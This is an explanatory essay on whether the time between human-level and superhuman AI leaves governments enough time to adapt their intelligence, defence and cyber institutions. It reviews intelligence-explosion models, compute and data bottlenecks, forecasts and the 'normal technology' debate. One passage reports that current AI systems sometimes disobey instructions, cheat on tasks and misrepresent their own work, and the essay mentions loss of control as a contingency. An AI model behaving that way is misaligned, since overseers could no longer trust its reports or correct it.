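# Whether the interval between human-level and superhuman AI leaves governments time to adapt their security institutions

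## What does it mean for governments to have enough time?

A state's security institutions are its intelligence, defence, counterintelligence and cyber-defence bodies, and their rules and staff. AI that matched human experts would change what these institutions have to guard and watch, and AI that far exceeded those experts would change it again. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe human-level AI as a concrete target for the coming decade at many of the largest AI organisations, and mostly discuss what might follow it. If superhuman AI came soon after human-level AI, a government that waited for human-level AI before reforming its agencies might not finish in time.

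*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, describes how AI systems could take over AI research and produce years of advances within months or less. The paper calls the evidence for such an intelligence explosion preliminary. It also argues that governments may need years to put safeguards in place, such as laws, institutions or physical defences, and that a government that waited for the capabilities to appear before starting would finish too late. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published by Defense One, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

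### An exchange on LessWrong

An argument about this problem on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, grew out of *US Govt Whistleblower guide (incomplete draft)* (2025). The guide, dated 20 May, was intended mainly for employees of American companies that hope to build superintelligent AI. Its author claimed no expert credentials and told whistleblowers not to follow the draft yet. Timing mattered because the law treats someone who discloses a state secret far more harshly than someone who discloses a company's embarrassing memo, so the author had to guess whether the US government would have classified AI companies' information by the time anybody leaked it.

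The author weakly disagreed with the objection that AI would advance faster than American intelligence agencies could adapt, and that much of the information would therefore never become secret. Superhuman AI by 2027 seemed to the author possible but unlikely, and arrival by 2030 would leave the agencies enough time. The author reasoned that legal classification could come first and operational security later. Legal classification is a formal decision that information is a state secret, which restricts who may hold or disclose it. The author argued that a government can do this quickly, without changing how an AI company is organised or how its staff work. Operational security (the people, buildings, computer systems and habits that prevent theft and leaks) might need several years. The author even thought a government could classify information after a leak, and listed cases in which, on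 the author's account, Washington had done so.

In the discussion under *US Govt Whistleblower guide (incomplete draft)*, a commenter who went through the draft line by line predicted that AI companies would not reach the secrecy of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, before the issue became moot. The commenter accepted that officials would want to classify things, but doubted that this would achieve much. An organisation that holds newly classified information must normally stop work until proper protections are in place, and in a race to build AI the people in charge may refuse to stop. If work continues as before, the information is as easy to steal as it was before it was classified. Real protection, from vetting staff to altering buildings, takes a long time, and longer still across several large private companies in peacetime.

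The commenter also distinguished between named and anonymous leakers, which explains much of the disagreement. Someone who leaks under their own name has to fear the document's legal status, while someone who leaks anonymously has to fear the actual protections, such as access logs and searches at the door. A foreign intelligence service is in much the same position as the anonymous leaker, since an American secrecy order does little to deter a spy who never expects to appear in an American court. The draft's argument therefore works fairly well for its original question of how much legal danger a whistleblower would face, but badly for the question of whether the secret is safe.

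Neither the commenter nor the author measured anything. The commenter admitted that they had never run such a programme and knew about the difficulties partly through gossip, and the author gave no figure for how long the protective measures would take beyond "multiple years". The exchange is useful because it shows that people disagree both about when superhuman AI will come and about when an institution has finished changing, so two people who expect superhuman AI in 2030 can still disagree about whether that leaves governments enough time.

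### Human-level AI, superhuman AI and the time between them

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as human experts. Superhuman AI, often called superintelligence or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work. Some writers, such as Genewein and colleagues, reserve the term superintelligence for systems more capable than large organisations of people. Forecasters who use this stricter definition will tend to give later dates than those who compare AI only with the best individual.

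The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force deals with the subject. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, three federal cyber agencies used the same phrase on 2 December 2026 for the leading models that American companies already have. An official statement about super intelligence is therefore not evidence that superhuman AI, in the sense above, exists or is near.

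Whether governments have enough time depends on three periods. Lead time runs from now until human-level AI arrives. The interval runs from then until superhuman AI arrives. Adaptation time runs from an institution's decision to make a change until the change works in practice. By this last definition, the commenter is right, because a secrecy order that nobody yet enforces inside the laboratory is a change still under way, however quickly a minister signed it.

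### Why human-level AI has no agreed date

AI improves unevenly across different kinds of work, so it will not reach human level in all of them at once. Chan and colleagues describe systems that have autonomously found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and that in some situations predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. They also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. GPT-6, one of the most capable models of 2026, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Whether AI is above or below human level therefore depends on the task, and setting a date for "human-level" AI requires deciding how many tasks, and which ones, it must perform at that level.

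Researchers define human-level AI in different ways. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and applies the kinds of tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old models, had a narrower range of abilities than such an adult but were far better at some tasks. Newer models are still uneven. A well-educated adult is a lower standard than an expert in every field, so an AI could meet it some time before it could replace a cryptographer or an experienced intelligence analyst.

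The word "human" is also ambiguous. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously, and that nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine ability across them, or how much time and computing power to allow the machine. An AI might match a good engineer when it can run all night but fall short when it has only a minute. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right for theory, but a loose comparison may still be good enough for a defence ministry deciding whether to start hiring.

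Other attempts split the idea into parts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 review of nine definitions and case studies by Morris and colleagues, who rated systems separately on depth (how well they perform compared with people) and breadth (how many kinds of task they cover). This describes current systems better than a single threshold does, because it allows a system to be far ahead on depth in one field and behind on breadth. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into families, including some that list capabilities and others that look for a single underlying mechanism, and finds none of them workable on its own. It warns that very large collections of narrow skills can come close to meeting a definition without having what the definition was meant to capture.

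Two forecasters can expect the same machines in the same years and still report different lead times and intervals, because they disagree about which machines count as human-level. A forecaster who dates human-level AI a year later reports a lead time one year longer and an interval one year shorter, so the sum of the two stays the same. The date of superhuman AI is also imprecise, but it does not depend on what counts as human-level.

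### The four jobs

"Adapting" covers several kinds of work, and a government can do well at one while neglecting another. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a vice president of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should understand the technology, look for security uses of it and plan for contingencies such as a Chinese lead or a loss of control over an AI system (Mitre, 2025). Defending secrets and networks brings the total to roughly four jobs.

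One job is to protect AI secrets. The most valuable are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because whoever copies them has the model. Training methods and plans also matter. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges security at the leading laboratories far too weak against the states most likely to attack them. In October 2026, Frudd reported, prosecutors accused a software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office where the company often discussed government work, product plans and strategy. Delay is especially harmful in this job because an intelligence service that has already copied a model's weights keeps them after the laboratory improves its security.

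Security institutions would also have to know what AI developers and rival states can do. Mitre stressed that governments are not building this technology themselves, so officials depend on what companies tell them. That may be too little because, according to Chan and colleagues, companies first use their most advanced systems internally, and much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify which indicators companies must report. Learning about rival states is harder still, because they have strong reasons to conceal their progress. SCSP, an American policy organisation, expects generative AI to help adversaries make it harder for intelligence agencies to discern their intentions and capabilities.

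Governments also need time to prepare defences against attacks that use AI. Mitre asked senators to imagine a company whose next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top one per cent of human programmers, and said that this could seriously disrupt the present balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. AI has moved some way towards this. Genewein and colleagues cite work by OpenAI in which AI found, checked and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system on much of the world's computing equipment. Attackers could use the same ability to find vulnerabilities to exploit. The joint statement of December 2026, as The Paypers summarised it, found no immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography in question, but the three agencies wanted government and industry to strengthen their systems before such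 capabilities spread to criminals and adversaries.

Speed helps the defender more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues suggest that in cyber defence, attack and protection could both move at the pace of AI. Protection against a biological weapon could not, since a virus spreads by itself while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time. Even cyber defence may be slower in practice, because a water utility still needs somebody to install the repair.

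The remaining job is to use AI inside the security institutions themselves. In *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence expected AI to sort collected information, find patterns and put the most urgent material before human analysts. It also warned that adversaries who adopted AI quickly could leave American agencies more open to deception and to the exposure of their sources. For Mitre, adoption means giving operators the technology to experiment with, on suitable networks and with enough computing power, which is harder than buying licences. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, parts of the intelligence system are modernising at different speeds, so faster collection can overwhelm the people who coordinate it, and analysis can be produced faster than existing channels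 can deliver it.

These jobs may take different amounts of time. A legislature might pass a reporting rule in one session, while the laboratories in its jurisdiction need years to protect themselves against theft. The work also varies by country. A state with no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) has fewer AI secrets to guard, but it must still watch foreign developers, defend its networks and bring AI into its own agencies. It also has less power to make those developers answer questions. Whether there is enough time can therefore differ between protecting model weights in California and securing a hospital's computers in Portugal.

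### When a change is in time

A change is in time if its start date plus its adaptation time falls no later than the arrival of superhuman AI. Measured from today, that gives:

delay before starting + adaptation time ≤ lead time + interval

Suppose, purely for illustration, that human-level AI is two years away, superhuman AI follows a year later, and a reform takes three years.

| When the government decides | When the reform works | Result |
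| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | Year 3 | Just in time |
| A year from now | Year 4 | One year late |
| When human-level AI arrives (year 2) | Year 5 | Two years late |

The interval is the same in every row. It alone determines whether a government has enough time only if the government waits for human-level AI before deciding anything, because it has then used up its lead time and must fit the whole reform into the interval. A government that starts earlier can complete a three-year reform even though the interval lasts one year. A long interval does little to help a government that spends most of it debating whether human-level AI has really arrived, and that debate could be long because the definitions are unsettled.

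Governments can also make a change in stages. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing in advance and activating those preparations as evidence emerges. A country could vet staff, write emergency rules and prepare secure buildings now, and leave only the final order for later. Most of the adaptation time would then fall within the lead time, and what remains after the alarm may be short enough to fit even a brief interval.

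Measured this way, the whistleblower guide assumed more time than the interval alone provides. From May 2025, an arrival in 2030 allowed roughly five years for the whole task, and an agency that had begun at once could have used all of them. An agency that begins in December 2026 has between three and four years. The secrecy order might take very little of that time, but the vetting and building work would take much more, and they determine when the job of protecting AI secrets is finished.

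## How long could the interval last?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it might take to get from a machine of about human intelligence to one far beyond it, and what people could still do in that time. He sorted the possible transitions by speed.

In Bostrom's slow case, the transition takes decades or centuries. Governments could try a response and, if it failed, try another. Universities could train new kinds of expert, and countries that feared an arms race could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. In the moderate case, it takes months or years. People would have some chance to respond, but he thought they would have to rely on existing institutions, with too little time to build new ones such as surveillance regimes or network security protocols. He also expected turmoil as states and other groups competed for advantage.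 In the fast case, it takes minutes, hours or days, nobody has time to deliberate, and the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand.

Bostrom considered the slow case improbable. He reasoned that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, and that the effort would jump once the system could do much of the work itself. Most of the later estimates below fall within his moderate case, which is the hardest to plan for because a month is too short for almost any reform, while several years might be enough for many.

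Experience with games also suggests a short interval. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, AI in chess and Go went from matching the best players to no longer benefiting from human input in a matter of years. But games have fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and much of an intelligence analyst's work has neither. A better reason to expect a short interval is that AI could do the research that improves AI.

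### How AI could speed up its own development

AI research can improve hardware or software. Better hardware takes years to have an effect because someone has to manufacture the chips and build the data centres, whereas a company can use better software almost at once to work on the next improvement. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software and treat the stock of chips as roughly fixed.

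They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about half a million tokens per human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems.

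A larger workforce makes research faster, but research keeps getting faster only if the workforce grows quickly enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A short model that economists developed for innovation in general shows when it does.

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much AI work a given stock of chips can do. Let L be the amount of research labour, and let g be the rate at which A grows, in per cent per year. Then:

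g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, the researchers are copies of the software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many copies, so L is proportional to A, or L = kA. Substituting this into the equation gives:

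g = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β. When r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. Growth continues at a steady rate when r equals 1 and gradually slows when r is below 1.

The ratio is also the number of times software can double, after research labour doubles once, before software's growth rate falls back to where it was. Once research is fully automated, each doubling of software doubles research labour, so software growth accelerates if the ratio is above one.

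### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r using historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

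The paper uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take roughly 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at the present rate takes about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues state in their supplementary material that this calculation assumes AI does all the research from the start, neither computing power nor data slows it down, and the effective workforce grows in exact proportion to the quality of the software. They call the last assumption potentially questionable where the software becomes more capable and not just cheaper to run, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. λ and β also have to stay the same with a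 far larger workforce. Economists have tested such models on industries that grew by a few per cent a year, which is much slower than an intelligence explosion would be.

The year and a half is the time until research reaches a certain speed. It is not a forecast of when superhuman AI arrives, because nobody knows how many doublings of software separate human-level from superhuman AI. In this model, though, the number of doublings makes little difference, because each takes much less time than the one before. Five take about 14 months, nine take 17, and even an infinite number would take only about 19. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at this extreme, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The length of the interval therefore depends mostly on when such limits take effect.

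The calculation may also be too cautious because it starts the first doubling at today's pace. Replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions might make research much faster straight away.

### Diminishing returns

In chip-making, farming and drug development, companies have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. The same could happen in AI research. However, Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and central estimates of r above 1 support their argument.

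The evidence is weak, however. The 90% credible intervals for the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. In the first two, r could plausibly be below 1, in which case automation would give a burst of progress that then faded. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. They also had to use data from years in which companies were rapidly buying more chips. Some apparent software progress may have come from the extra computing power, or have been possible only because of it, in which case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

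The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would bring r just under 1 and stop the acceleration. A fairer adjustment would lower both λ and β but keep their ratio, r, at about 1.4, because the historical data constrain the ratio better than either exponent. The tenfold pace then arrives after about 23 months instead of 17, so the unusual value of λ matters much less than the uncertainty about r.

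### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If an AI company suddenly had a million researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious a compute bottleneck would be. To do this they needed the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better or smaller experiments. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon achieve very little without extra chips, and an intelligence explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if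 ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and they used how far the companies shifted spending from people to chips to estimate σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. A simple economic model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. But frontier models also grew over those years, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a huge one. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the size of frontier models, σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

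Neither result deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used three times as much computing power for training as for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly distorted.

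The disagreement is over whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and a large automated workforce might get better at it. If it did not, the shortage of chips could extend the interval from months to the time it takes to build more data centres.

### Data, and what AI would become superhuman at

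Developers trained earlier models largely on internet text and expert demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to give useful demonstrations to a system more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided these limits by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed.

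AI research suits this method well, because an AI can make a change, run a test and see whether the result improved. Biology suits it less well, because experiments have to wait for cells to grow. Judging a foreign leader's intentions might suit it worst of all, because the answer may not be clear for years, if ever.

Cunningham and colleagues include this difference in their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. The loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI research could accelerate sharply while broad capabilities improve at an ordinary rate. Ord similarly argues that even an AI with unlimited computing power might not outperform people at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

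This makes the interval longer, since superhuman AI has to exceed experts in nearly all intellectual work. But the extra time helps security institutions less than its length suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues expect software to be among the first fields to advance. The people who defend government networks could therefore face superhuman attackers well before the interval ends.

### Tasks that resist automation

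A research project needs many kinds of work, and the slowest can hold up the rest. Suppose people still had to do a tenth of the work while AI did everything else instantly. If no project could skip any of the human work, research would become at most ten times faster, however many AI researchers the company ran. If people had to do a twentieth of the work, the limit would be twenty times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, separates two effects of better software, which makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A one per cent improvement in software changes the two by different percentages. In the model, tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Cheaper AI labour therefore helps less and less as more of it goes to tasks that are already automated, and the remaining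 human share becomes more important.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts" that start quickly and then stall. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training a model and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half. Some improvements are also limited because little inefficiency remains to remove. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. A spurt might take AI past human level in some kinds of work and then stall, which would give governments more time, or it might continue if AI learned to do the remaining tasks soon enough.

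Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others, who found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. But nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Long training runs

Some steps in AI development take time no matter how capable the researchers are. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a new model cannot help with research until it has been trained. Ord argues that economists' models have neglected this "generation time", which is how long one generation of AI takes to help produce the next.

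Ord illustrates its importance with an old example by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. After four years the computers are infinitely fast. They reach infinite speed only because each round is shorter than the one before. Ord shows that if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and the growth never becomes infinite, no matter how much each round improves the software.

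In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, a constant ratio like the one in Solomonoff's example. A minimum generation time of three months would change the result a great deal. If each training run doubled the software once, doublings could come no faster than every three months, only one and a half times today's pace. To reach ten times today's pace, every run would have to improve the software about a hundredfold.

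Developers may find ways around this. They can keep improving an existing model after its main training, and more efficient training would let them reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also from 2026, measures the full delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. Shorter training runs would remove only part of that delay if a company still spent weeks testing each model before researchers could use it.

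Ord thinks progress is likely to go through several phases. First, AI gradually takes over from human researchers and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can fall no further, progress continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. It finally levels off as the software approaches some limit. That limit might come from chip design, the training data or the kind of algorithm, so an explosion could stop well short of the greatest intelligence possible. Ord does not find this particularly reassuring, because even if AI made research ten times faster and the acceleration stopped there, a decade of progress would still fit into a year.

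### How much AI research does AI already do?

Companies have quickly automated more of their work. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Researchers have also built an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference.

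AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

The amount of code can grow faster than progress does. At Anthropic, the number of lines each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but they are still weak at complicated debugging.

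To judge whether the loop can already sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether progress in AI would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

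The return to research is r in the earlier model. The paper sets it at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, and it estimates the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity must then be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

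To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, the gain averages about 9% per point, which is too small for the loop to sustain itself.

The gap is narrower than it looks because the threshold depends on r. Replacing their value of 1 with Chan and colleagues' average of about 1.4 lowers the threshold from 15% to about 11%. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, the fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and if they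 exaggerated it, the true figure is below 9%.

Even a precise measurement would not show how long the interval would last. Ord points out that a loop can strengthen or weaken later, so nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from the loop's behaviour over a limited period. A government that tracked the measurement could still learn that the loop was getting stronger.

### The published estimates

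Forecasters start and stop the clock at different events, so their figures are not directly comparable.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates AI progress from the point when AI has fully automated AI research. Its many simulations vary the initial jump in speed, r, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. The paper gives a probability of about 60% that software improvements would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. The limits were especially uncertain because the estimates came largely from interviews. In a LessWrong comment, one of the authors agreed that the simulations had used far too narrow a range for the limits, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

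*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, covers technology in general. Its forecast starts from the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, whereas AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year if the trends at the time continued. More efficient software would account for a tenfold increase and more chips for a further two and a half times. Forethought therefore expects a century of technological progress in under ten years. To illustrate the effect on governments, the paper imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

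The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes able to replace the best programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August. It becomes far better than those researchers in November and superhuman in December, nine months after the first stage. The group has since published the AI Futures Model (2026), so the nine months should not be read as its current forecast.

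Many researchers do not expect change that fast. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, describes disagreement among researchers over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites surveys of large numbers of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines becoming able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

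| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI fully automates AI research | AI has made more than three years of progress at recent rates | Under 1 year (about 60% likely) |
| Chan and colleagues | AI fully automates AI research | Software improves ten times as fast as today | About 1.5 years, if nothing else slows it |
| Forethought | AI matches total human research effort | A century of technological progress is complete | Under 10 years |
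| AI Futures Project, 2025 scenario | AI can replace the best programmers | Superhuman AI | 9 months |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Explosive technological growth | Within 2 years (only 20% likely) |

None of these estimates covers exactly the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Only the AI Futures Project's estimate ends at superhuman AI, and it starts early, when AI has mastered programming but not most other work. Davidson and Houlden measure an amount of progress that may or may not be enough to span the interval. The surveyed researchers' estimate starts latest, when AI can do every task more cheaply than people, which is already beyond human-level AI in the sense of matching experts. Their 20% also refers to the growth that might follow such machines, so it does not imply an 80% chance that superhuman AI itself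 would take longer than two years.

The choice of starting point matters most for AI research. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate it before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success and gives a company a great advantage over competitors. Acceleration could then begin while AI still falls short of experts in law, diplomacy or intelligence analysis. Part of the year and a half would pass before human-level AI arrived, and the interval could be shorter than the table suggests. It could also be longer, if AI became superhuman at programming and mathematics but took many more years to master everything else.

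If Davidson and Houlden or the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario are roughly right, a three-year reform that begins when human-level AI arrives will finish too late. The same reform could finish in time if compute, training runs or the slowest human tasks delayed superhuman AI by several years, but a government would probably not know whether it had that long until some of the interval had already passed.

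## Does the deadline come from what AI can do or from how it is used?

The estimates of the interval concern what AI can do, but a new capability changes little outside the laboratory until people use it. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology like AI takes decades to transform the economy and society. That would give institutions time to adapt even if AI itself improved suddenly.

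### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: researchers invent a method, developers build products with it, people start to adopt the products, and organisations slowly change their structure and habits to get the most out of them. Electricity went through the same stages. Factory owners at first replaced steam power with electric power and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years because owners had to redesign whole factories around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers.

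Different things limit how fast AI products are developed and how fast they are adopted. The AI program AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let them collect better driving data, but it took more than two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people while it learns. Buyers also have reasons to move slowly. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. An intelligence agency is more like the hospital than the chess program, because its mistakes can do serious harm.

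Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because most benefits and risks come from using AI rather than developing it. In their newsletter post *AGI is not a milestone*, they conclude that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for policymakers.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. In September 2025, they noted on AI as Normal Technology that most doctors in one American survey used AI, but that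 this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger argument about the economy as a whole, because doctors can start using chatbots long before hospitals reorganise around them. But a security institution has to prepare for its most aggressive opponent, and one hostile service that adopts a tool quickly can do serious damage while others are still planning to buy it.

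### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded

In the same September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself. Two months later, they and the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the consequences would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed, but they do not expect this to happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace.

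Narayanan attached the same condition in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He defended the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He also said that the last stage, in which organisations change, had not really started even in software engineering.

If human-level AI arrives within a few years and quickly improves itself, even Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident that its effects will be slow. A government therefore cannot rely on their essay in this case, which is the one that should worry it most.

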